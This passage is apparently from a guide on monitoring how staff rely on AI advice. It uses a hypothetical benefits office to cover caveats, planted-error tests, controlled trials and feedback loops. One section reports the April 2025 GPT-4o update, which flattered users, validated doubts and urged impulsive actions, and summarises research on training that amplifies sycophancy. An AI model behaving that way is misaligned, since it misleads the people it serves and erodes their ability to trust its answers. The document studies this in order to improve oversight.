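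Mean confidence was 77 per cent with AI and 65 per cent without it. Since about half the advice was right, accuracy with AI averaged roughly 51 per cent. People overestimated their performance by about 26 points with AI and 20 without it. This difference was much smaller than in Marcoccia and colleagues' study, where nearly all the advice was wrong. Operators can therefore expect this difference to depend heavily on how often the system is right.

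Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". Their data show what people answered but not how much they thought first. They count every case of someone following a wrong answer as surrender, even if that person read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. For monitoring, "over-reliance" is the safer term, because it doesn't imply anything about what the user was thinking.

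Their third experiment is more encouraging. Some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode 42 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. An office can't easily pay caseworkers per right answer, but it can tell them which answers its audits found wrong.

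### What survives in the record

Staff can measure the last stage by using the trace identifiers to find the case notes for the 300 answers with a caveat. Suppose 120 of those notes, or 40 per cent, keep the caveat. Since only 240 caveats were visible on the screen, caseworkers kept half of those they could see. If the screen showed all 300 and caseworkers still kept half, 150 notes would include the caveat. The office would gain more by changing how caseworkers write notes than by redesigning the screen.

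Staff need a rule for what counts as keeping a caveat. "Probably over the limit" and "over the limit, confirm lodger's rent" both keep it, while "over the limit, per assistant" does not, because it names the source without expressing doubt. Two people should independently code some of the same notes to see whether they apply the rule the same way.

A missing caveat is not always a loss. A caseworker who looks up the rule and settles the question is right to leave the caveat out. If 60 of the 180 notes without a caveat record such a check, the 300 caveats divide like this:

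| What happened to the caveat | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the note | 120 | 40% |
| Left out after a recorded check | 60 | 20% |
| Left out with no recorded check | 120 | 40% |

The office should try to reduce the number of cases in the last row. Some of those caseworkers may have checked the answer without recording it, but a supervisor who reads the note can't tell, and may treat a guess as an established fact about the family. The button that copies an answer into the note could also copy its caveat. The survival rate would then probably rise even if caseworkers paid no more attention to the caveats, so the office would need to look at recorded checks instead.

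### The case against more caveats

Making the assistant express more doubt may not make up for the doubt that gets lost. Of the office's 300 answers with a caveat, 195 were right. If caseworkers rejected all 300, they would avoid 105 errors but lose 195 right answers. If they learned that most caveats were false alarms, they might ignore all of them, as many clinicians appear to do with automated alerts.

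Checking is better than either, but it takes time. At five minutes each, checking the 300 answers with caveats would take 25 hours and could catch 105 errors, or about one every 14 minutes. Checking all 1,000 would catch 300 errors, or one every 17 minutes, so the present caveats save very little work per error caught. If the caveats were on the 300 answers with the lowest confidence instead, checking those would catch an error every 12 or 13 minutes.

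Telling a model to sound doubtful can also change its answer. In one of Steyvers and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 answered a physics question correctly, but when told to write a very short explanation of why it was not sure, it ended by recommending a different, wrong option. An office that changes its prompt to produce more caveats should therefore audit the answers again, as well as their tone.

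The office can use the model's confidence to decide how many answers should carry a caveat. With the figures from the calibration table, the choices are:

| Answers with a caveat | Wrong answers covered | Right answers with a caveat | Share of caveats on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence only (300) | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| Low and medium (700) | 240 | 460 | 34% |
| All (1,000) | 300 | 700 | 30% |

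Extending caveats to the medium group covers twice as many errors but adds 280 caveats to right answers. That may be worthwhile for questions where a wrong "no" could make a family lose its benefits, but excessive for questions about the wording of a letter. Whichever cut-off the office chooses, it should compare over-reliance and under-reliance for answers with and without a caveat. The caveats are working if caseworkers reject more wrong answers when there is a caveat but hardly any more right ones, rather than just becoming warier of both.

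## Testing reviewers with planted errors and controlled comparisons

The benefits office still has only a rough idea of how many wrong answers its caseworkers catch. In its audit, caseworkers overrode 5 of 32 wrong answers, or 16 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 32 per cent, which includes both the 15 per cent of case B and the 30 per cent of case A. Experts took 40 hours to find those 32 errors, and finding the same number would take longer with a more accurate assistant. If it were wrong once in 1,000 answers, experts would have to read about 50,000 answers to find 50 errors, which would take 5,000 hours.

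The office can avoid this by planting errors, which means putting known mistakes in front of caseworkers and counting how many they catch.

### How to plant errors

1. Choose realistic errors. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, describe two sources. An organisation can alter a correct AI output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes the AI would never make. Or it can reuse mistakes that people have already corrected, which are realistic but limited in number. The office could use both, with outdated limits, missed exceptions and reversed conclusions in roughly the proportions its audits found.
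2. Set the frequency. Ten planted errors a week for five weeks gives 50. That is one answer in 1,000, so it hardly changes how often caseworkers see a wrong answer. A program should choose the times and the caseworkers at random.
3. Tell staff that tests occur, what the office will do with the results and who will see them, but not when the tests will come.
4. Intercept each error before it has any effect. The right answer should appear as soon as the caseworker records a decision or closes the window, and the system should block the case until she has read it. Someone should also confirm at the end of each day that no planted error is still open.
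5. Score detection by a rule written in advance. A caseworker catches the error if she rejects it, corrects it or refers it to a supervisor because she doubts it. Reporting it with the button is a separate measure. The log should mark every planted error so that nobody later counts it as the assistant's own.

The fourth step rules out planting errors in much of the office's work. On 6 October the caseworker told the client that the family was over the limit before she saved anything, so a correction on saving would have come too late. The office should therefore plant errors only in written work, such as letters and applications, which doesn't reach a client until somebody sends it.

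Suppose caseworkers catch 8 of the 50 planted errors. That is again 16 per cent, with an interval of about 8 to 29 per cent. The result fits case B and narrowly excludes the 30 per cent of case A, but if caseworkers had caught one more error, the interval would have reached 31 per cent. With 200 planted errors and the same detection rate, the interval would run from 12 to 22 per cent.

The office can now also estimate how often caseworkers report the errors they notice. If they notice 16 per cent of the week's 800 wrong answers, that is about 128, and the 24 reports cover 19 per cent of those. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate alone, the share could be anywhere from 11 to 36 per cent. The estimate assumes that caseworkers spot errors as well on the phone as in written work, but they are probably worse on the phone.

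### Airport X-ray screening

Airports have planted errors in live work for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (June 2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. Officials hoped it would record how screeners responded and make them more diligent.

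Typically, 1 to 4 per cent of bags get a false image. When a screener presses the button to report a suspicious item, the screen immediately shows whether the item was a test. If it was, she examines the same bag again without the false image. The bag stays at the checkpoint throughout, so interception is much easier than in a phone call.

The best evidence on how well planted images measure detection comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019, and nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

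But screeners caught 79 per cent of the real items and a larger share of the planted images. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that someone who catches 90 per cent of planted images would catch 90 per cent of real threats. Scores on planted images are better for comparing groups or following a trend.

It takes a surprisingly large number of images to compare individuals. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. They cite a minimum of 0.7 for a first indication and at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for someone. The number of planted images each screener needed was:

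| Reliability | First half-year | Eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

At one planted error per 1,000 answers, a caseworker who asks 100 questions a week would see one about every ten weeks. She would need 18 years to see even 93 of them. The office can measure the detection rate across all its staff, but it has no basis for ranking individual caseworkers.

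The numbers rose because the average hit rate approached its maximum, which left less room for differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of its images every year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones once the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

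### Errors that are too easy and tests that change behaviour

Planted images don't always look realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. They judged that 34 per cent either had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for images projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8 per cent for those projected onto a bag. So whether a planted error looks natural can depend on where it appears as well as on the error itself.

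Planting errors that are too easy to spot can badly inflate the detection rate. Suppose the office plants 25 realistic errors and 25 glaring ones, such as a limit of $34 a month. If caseworkers catch 4 of the realistic errors and 20 of the glaring ones, the overall detection rate is 48 per cent, three times the rate for realistic errors. The office can check for this by comparing the detection rate for planted errors with the rate for natural errors found in its audits, as airports can with covert tests. In the example, caseworkers catch 16 per cent of both the realistic planted errors and the natural ones, although both rates are imprecise.

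The test may also make people more alert. People are more likely to miss things that seldom occur, and airports use planted images partly to counteract this. Ten planted errors a week would make little difference in an office that already gets 800 wrong answers. But if the assistant were wrong only once in 1,000 answers, planting errors at the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent would make errors about 30 times as common. Caseworkers might then catch a far larger share of errors than they would without the test. That could be a good reason to continue planting errors, but the office could not use the result to estimate what share caseworkers would catch after the planting stopped.

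Announcing the test could also affect how many errors staff catch. To measure this, the office could tell a randomly chosen half of its teams about the test a month before the other half, and use audits to compare how many natural errors each half catches. It should also tell staff to treat every suspicious answer as a real error. Buser and colleagues mention the risk that screeners who learn that a bag contains no planted image will wrongly assume it is safe.

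Detection rates should be read alongside a measure of false alarms, because a screener who stopped every bag would catch every planted image. The airport's system did not record false alarms in a usable form, but the office already has an under-reliance rate of 9.5 per cent from its audit. If detection rises from 16 to 30 per cent while under-reliance rises to 25 per cent, caseworkers have become more suspicious of all answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

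Planted errors can still help show when people stop noticing mistakes. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes. Their detection rate fell slowly at first, then faster. An office could use planted errors to compare the first and last hours of a shift, provided it pooled results from many caseworkers.

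### Consent and where not to plant errors

Staff may accept these tests if they agree to the rules beforehand, but may feel betrayed if they discover them afterwards. European airports have to give extra training to screeners who score below a threshold. A benefits office that did the same with far fewer planted errors would be punishing people largely for bad luck. It could instead share the results anonymously with the whole team, a suggestion by the consultant Leigh Coney reported in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. A caseworker could then learn that most of her colleagues also missed a planted error, such as an outdated income limit.

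Planted errors should never be able to affect clients, who have not agreed to the test. This rules out planting them in live phone calls, emergencies, and any system that acts as soon as someone approves an output. It also rules out work where the correction could confuse people, for instance if a doctor under pressure has to remember which of two doses was the test. In these settings, organizations can use invented cases or replay old ones. Reviewers will probably be more careful when they know the whole session is an exercise, so a poor result is more informative than a good one.

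### Withholding the AI's output

Planted errors show whether people catch mistakes, but not whether they would do better without the AI. To find out, the office can withhold the assistant's answer from a random share of cases and have experts judge the final decisions. Suppose caseworkers get 338 of 400 cases right with the assistant and 312 of 400 without it. The assistant raises accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 12 points.

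The office should count every case in the group to which it was assigned, even if a caseworker who wasn't shown the AI's answer asked another chatbot on her phone. It should also measure the total time spent on each case, including checking. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, after which someone spends 11 hours verifying them.

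In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists judged cases with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information when they were not. The office would miss such a problem if it looked only at wrong answers that people accepted.

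A larger comparison took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its AI assistant, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a warning that the clinician can choose to read, and red for one that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the assistant. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors in the group with AI, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

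Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, ran that study together. A randomised trial followed, with researchers from several other institutions. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI group but was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08).

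The two results are compatible. Most patients recover from minor illnesses even after a poor decision, so fewer errors may not produce a measurable difference within two weeks. But the reviewers in both studies judged care from the written record, and Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool wrote more comprehensive notes. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore reflect better notes. This evidence does not fully justify the title of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

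The trial also shows that a comparison of averages can miss under-reliance, which was apparently Penda's main problem with the 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed. The experts judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20 per cent and partly in 57 per cent. The experts considered 72 per cent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

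AI Consult also reads what a clinician has already written, so she records her judgment before seeing its response. The random sample of first answers suggested earlier would show whether recording their own judgment first helps caseworkers reject wrong answers.

### Changing the label, the warning or the style

An organisation can also show everyone the same output and vary the information that comes with it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. Each teacher saw a student's exercise wrongly graded 5 out of 10, with a randomly assigned label attributing the grade to either a colleague or an AI system. The grade was too harsh in one version of the exercise, which deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, which deserved a 2. Teachers could easily work out the right grade from a list showing which of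 the student's five answers were correct.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised grade was from the right one. In the harsh version, the average gap was about 1.4 points with the colleague's label and 1.6 with the AI label. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the researchers found a difference of 0.3 points, or 22 per cent of the gap with the colleague's label. In the lenient version, the AI label made no significant difference, but the estimate was much less precise.

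Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes this as a large fall in the likelihood of correction, but the 22 per cent refers to the size of the remaining error, not the share of teachers who left the grade unchanged. The error that remained under both labels is at least as worrying. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, their own grades retained nearly half of the original three-point error.

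It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see a strict AI system as competent. But they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and they report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. The larger effects among younger and more technologically confident teachers are also tentative, because some of the groups' intervals overlap.

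The experiment gives the benefits office a reason to plant both wrongful approvals and wrongful denials. Caseworkers may be better at noticing when the assistant wrongly approves a family, and a single detection rate would hide the difference.

Warnings and links to sources are easier to change than people's habits. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Liao and Sundar tested a warning and ways of checking answers with 477 people. Participants asked a health chatbot one question and got a false answer, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The chatbot's style was either more or less conversational. Participants saw a small warning icon, a button they had to press to check the answer, a button they could choose to press, or none of these.

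People found the false answer more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The warning icon alone did not change this, and trust fell only among those who pressed a button to check the answer. Nearly half pressed it when given the choice. But people who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so comparing them with those who don't would exaggerate the button's effect. The fair comparison is between everyone offered the button and everyone not offered it. Since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether checking also helps people recognise right answers.

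The office could run a version of this test with planted errors, showing half of its caseworkers the source passage beside the answer and the other half only a link. Suppose each group gets 100 planted errors, and caseworkers catch 28 with the passage and 16 with the link. The difference is 12 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 23. Even a large improvement is therefore only just detectable with 200 planted errors, and testing four designs would take several times as long.

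Such changes are worth testing before they are adopted, because many don't work. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, interventions improved appropriate reliance in 7 studies, worsened it in 5 and had no clear effect in 6. Making people think before they saw or accepted the AI's advice tended to help, as did a second opinion. Showing the AI's uncertainty, or explaining its advice with examples or with the features it was based on, tended to have no effect.

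However, this does not mean that a new design has a 7 in 18 chance of working, because the review's list of negative influences includes difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, which nobody would introduce as an improvement. A tally also counts a tiny effect the same as a large one.

### Why good AI can make checking harder to motivate

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that careful oversight becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox (summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). An employer can't see how hard someone is checking, so it has to reward results. But when the AI is nearly always right, a person who checks nothing gets almost the same results as one who checks everything.

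Suppose checking an answer costs a caseworker $2 worth of effort and always reveals an error, and that the office pays a bonus for every final answer that is right. If 8 per cent of the assistant's answers are wrong, checking raises her chance of a bonus from 92 to 100 per cent. It is worth her while only if 8 per cent of the bonus is at least $2:

smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile = cost of checking / share of answers wrong

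| Share of answers wrong | Bonus per right answer | Cost for 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $25 | $250,000 |
| 1% | $200 | $2 million |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $20 million |

Yin and colleagues prove more generally that as long as pay depends only on whether final answers are right, the cost rises without limit as errors disappear. More complicated bonuses of this kind can only slow the increase. Random spot checks have the same weakness, because the AI is also right in nearly all the answers the employer checks.

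Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers for catching them. If one answer in 50 contains a planted error, a bonus of $100 for each one caught makes checking worthwhile. The bonuses cost the office an average of $2 per answer, however accurate the assistant becomes. Yin and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations, where they assumed how people would respond to money, so nobody yet knows how well it works with real reviewers.

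Several assumptions behind the paradox are doubtful at a benefits office. One is that the employer can reward people but never penalise them. A caseworker who could lose $25, or her job, for passing on a wrong answer would have a reason to check even without a bonus. The office might regret using penalties, though, because staff who fear them are less likely to report their own mistakes.

The proof also assumes that the employer rewards right answers in general. If the office logged both the assistant's answer and the caseworker's decision, it could pay only for confirmed corrections, at an average cost of $2 per answer. But if the assistant were wrong once in 1,000 answers, the bonus would have to be $2,000, and a caseworker who asks 100 questions a week would have a chance to earn it only about once every ten weeks. Planting errors allows the office to pay smaller bonuses more regularly.

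Reviewers in the model know exactly how often the AI is wrong. Real caseworkers may overestimate the assistant and stop checking too early, or underestimate it and keep checking longer than the model predicts. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misjudgements affect workers' effort as AI improves. Caseworkers may also check because they care about the family, not only for the bonus, although the low detection rate in the example suggests that caring is not enough.

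Another assumption is that people can't tell where errors are likely. At the office, the assistant is wrong on 14 per cent of questions about exceptions and 4 per cent of simple ones, so the office can concentrate its checks on the exceptions. Wharton similarly recommends that organisations prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others.

Less checking also doesn't necessarily mean more harm. With 8 per cent of answers wrong and a detection rate of 16 per cent, 672 errors a week get past the caseworkers. If only 1 per cent of answers were wrong and caseworkers stopped checking altogether, 100 errors a week would get past them. The office should worry about the decline in checking mainly if the remaining errors are much more serious, or if the assistant could suddenly get worse.

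Caseworkers could also catch fewer errors because they have lost the skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people as maintaining their skill mainly by dealing with the AI's failures, so the more reliable the AI is, the larger the share of cases they have to work on themselves to stay in practice. This too is theory, but the office can look for both effects by planting errors at the same low rate as the assistant improves. If detection falls, the office can give caseworkers a set of old answers, tell them that some are wrong and allow plenty of time. Those who find the errors have the skill but had stopped looking for errors, while those who miss them even then need practice.

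## Detecting feedback loops between users and the system

If caseworkers lose the skill of finding errors, the assistant has changed the people who are supposed to check it. Their reactions can also change the assistant, or the data that the office uses to judge it. Four kinds of feedback loop can mislead an operator:

| Loop | How it works | What looks like good news |
|---|---|---|
| Training on approval | Developers train the model to give answers that users rate highly | Ratings rise |
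| Reusing accepted answers | The office treats answers that nobody rejected as correct | Measured accuracy rises |
| Learning the system's errors | Users start making the assistant's mistakes on their own | Overrides fall |
| Changing the outcome | People act on a prediction and so affect whether it comes true | Predictions look more accurate |

### Training on user approval

When a developer uses user ratings to train a model to give answers that users rate highly, the next version gets better ratings, which the developer may take as proof of improvement. But if users rate some answers highly because those answers agree with them, each round of training can make the model more sycophantic.

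ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic after an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

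OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

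OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a launch over problems with the model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good, and try some updates on volunteers first. In its earlier statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help with flattery that users tire of, but users can stay satisfied if they never discover an error.

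The episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because the company changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied the mechanism directly. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model agrees with it in a share *p* of its answers and corrects it in the rest. In an idealised version of this training, the share changes as follows:

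share agreeing after training = *p* × *w* / (*p* × *w* + 1 − *p*)

Here *w* is the average weight that training gives to agreeing answers divided by the average weight it gives to correcting ones. An answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward score.

| Share agreeing before | After, if agreement has twice the weight | After, if correction has twice the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
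| 1% | 2% | 0.5% |

Training therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward favours, but it has little effect where the model almost never agreed with the mistake beforehand.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them, using factual questions on which the user doubted the right answer or suggested a wrong one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

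Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. They did not test this, but when a chatbot has rating buttons, the person rating the answer is normally the one who asked the question.

Users can also give a more reliable model lower ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. In a test that repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer, the version told to prioritise accuracy over agreement ended up right on 81.9 per cent of questions, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version with no special instructions. But when 200 people each discussed policy topics with one of four versions, the version told to prioritise accuracy scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, while the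 one with no special instructions scored 4.41.

The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks. The instructions may also have changed the model's tone, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed with them more than the disagreement itself. More sycophancy doesn't always bring higher ratings, since two versions told to be sycophantic were not rated significantly better than the ordinary one, which was already quite sycophantic.

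### Reusing accepted answers

The benefits office could be tempted to save money on audits by counting every answer that caseworkers accept as correct. Suppose 800 of the week's 10,000 answers are wrong and caseworkers overturn 15 per cent of those, or 120. If they never overturn a right answer, the labels look like this:

| | Really right | Really wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, so labelled right | 9,200 | 680 | 9,880 |
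| Overturned, so labelled wrong | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The labels show an accuracy of 98.8 per cent, when the truth is 92 per cent.

Real caseworkers also overturn some right answers. At the audit's rate of 9.5 per cent, they would overturn 874, and the accuracy measured from the labels would be 90.1 per cent. This is close to the true accuracy only because the 680 wrong answers still counted as right happen to offset most of the 874 right answers counted as wrong.

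The labels do more harm if the office uses them to choose a new model. Suppose it turns the week's questions into a test in which the official answer is the assistant's if the caseworker accepted it and her correction if she overturned it. If she overturns only wrong answers and her corrections are all right, the present assistant scores 98.8 per cent. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 93.2 per cent, because it would lose marks on the 680 questions where the official answer is wrong, and the office would keep its present assistant instead.

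Retraining on these labels rewards the model for repeating the same 680 errors. It can help only with the kinds of errors that people catch, which tend to be the obvious ones. Suppose 200 of the 800 errors are obvious and 600 are subtle, and caseworkers overturn 100 of the obvious ones but only 20 of the subtle ones. If retraining removes all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the true accuracy rises from 92 to 94 per cent. The accuracy measured against the labels rises to 99.8 per cent, because caseworkers now overturn only 20 answers. The assistant has improved, but caseworkers now catch 3 per cent of its errors instead of 15.

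Errors can also persist without retraining. On 6 October the caseworker copied the wrong income limit into a case note. If the office later lets the assistant search case notes, the assistant may find that note and repeat the old limit, even though the manual is now correct. Another caseworker may copy the answer into a second note, and the next search will find two documents that seem to confirm each other.

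Having people review a model's labels isn't a reliable safeguard against feedback loops. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled themes in community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. People who saw suggestions tended to adopt them. They were no faster than the others but felt more confident. When the model was scored against labels from people who had seen suggestions, its measured performance rose significantly.

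AI suggestions can also influence experts. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators chose the same labels as the model 43.9 per cent of the time when they worked alone and 71.5 per cent when they saw its suggestions. Greater agreement with a model doesn't necessarily make labels less accurate, and the themes in Schroeder and colleagues' study were partly a matter of interpretation. But *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which wrong suggestions made people's labels less accurate. It also warns against using one AI system to validate another's output, because doing so can give a false sense of accuracy.

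*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that repeatedly retraining a model on data that includes its own past outputs can make it more useful while amplifying its biases. It also derives conditions under which the amplification stays within limits. An office therefore can't assume that an update that improves overall accuracy helps every group of clients.

### Learning the system's errors

Even if nobody retrains the assistant, its users may change. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in three steps:

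1. Fifty people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements. It classified 65 per cent of new sets as more sad, so it had amplified the small human bias.
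3. Another 50 people judged 300 sets each. After each judgement they saw the model's answer and could change their own. Their initial judgements were "more sad" 50.7 per cent of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4 per cent in the last.

The last result is important because it uses the judgements people made before they saw the model's answer for that set. They must therefore have picked up the bias from its earlier answers.

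The model amplified the bias because the human judgements were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced the bias, but when they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every set as more sad, because always giving the more common answer was the most accurate strategy available. An office whose caseworkers often disagree should therefore be especially wary of training a model on their decisions.

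In a comparison group, people saw other people's answers instead of the model's, and their bias did not grow significantly. Part of the difference came from what participants believed about where the answers came from. When the researchers presented the model's answers as a person's, the share of "more sad" judgements rose to only 55.3 per cent in the last block.

In a second experiment, people estimated what share of dots was moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally. Surveying caseworkers about whether the assistant has changed their judgement could therefore easily miss the effect.

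Glickman and Sharot also used images from a real system, Stable Diffusion, which showed White men in 85 per cent of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, people picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no rise.

These experiments were careful, but they followed only one cycle of the feedback loop. The researchers did not train a second model on the newly biased judgements or test how long the bias lasted. The findings also may not apply to caseworkers, who can look up a rule, unlike people judging faces for half a second.

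The risk at the office is greatest for rules that caseworkers seldom look up. A caseworker who has read many times that a lodger's rent counts as income may start to say so without asking, even when it doesn't. She will then override the assistant less often, and anyone who treats her view as the correct answer will conclude that the assistant has improved. Benk and Sokol similarly argue that an AI system that changes its users' beliefs or goals also shifts the benchmark for judging whether it deserves their trust.

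### Predictions that change the outcome

Some AI systems predict what will happen to a person, and their operators check the predictions against what later happened. This kind of check works for weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather, but it can fail in a hospital, where staff treat patients differently because of the prediction and can change the outcome.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would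 have benefited.

With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, six-month survival could change like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 survive | 60 survive |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 survive | 20 survive |
| Model's AUC | 60% | 71% |

Although 20 more patients have died, the AUC, which measures discrimination, rises because the gap between the two groups has widened. The model therefore appears better at predicting who will survive.

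Conversely, a model that helps patients can appear to perform worse. Suppose that, without extra care, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients on a ward would deteriorate. A model identifies the high-risk patients, staff give them extra care, and only 12 of them deteriorate. The AUC falls from 66 to 53 per cent, little better than guessing, because the two groups now have similar outcomes. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model even though its use had kept 18 patients from deteriorating.

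Calibration has a similar problem. van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simplified setting with two kinds of patient, where the hospital treated either everyone or no one before deploying the model. They prove that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no useful difference to treatment. Either the decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for patients whose outcome did not depend on the treatment. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the examples show that predictive accuracy can't stand in for patients' outcomes.

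Retraining can then undo the benefit. If the ward retrains its model on recent records, the new model will predict that only 12 per cent of high-risk patients will deteriorate, because the patients in those records got extra care. If staff give extra care only above a predicted risk of 20 per cent, they will stop giving it to these patients, and the deterioration rate will return to 30 per cent. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem, in which a new risk score is miscalibrated because the old one had already influenced what people did.

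How much clinicians trust a model can also affect how quickly anyone notices that it has got worse. In one simulation in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), detection took much longer when clinicians followed the model closely, treating nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50 per cent and almost nobody below it. In another simulation, their trust made little difference. The effect depended on which patients remained in the monitored group and how much their risk had changed.

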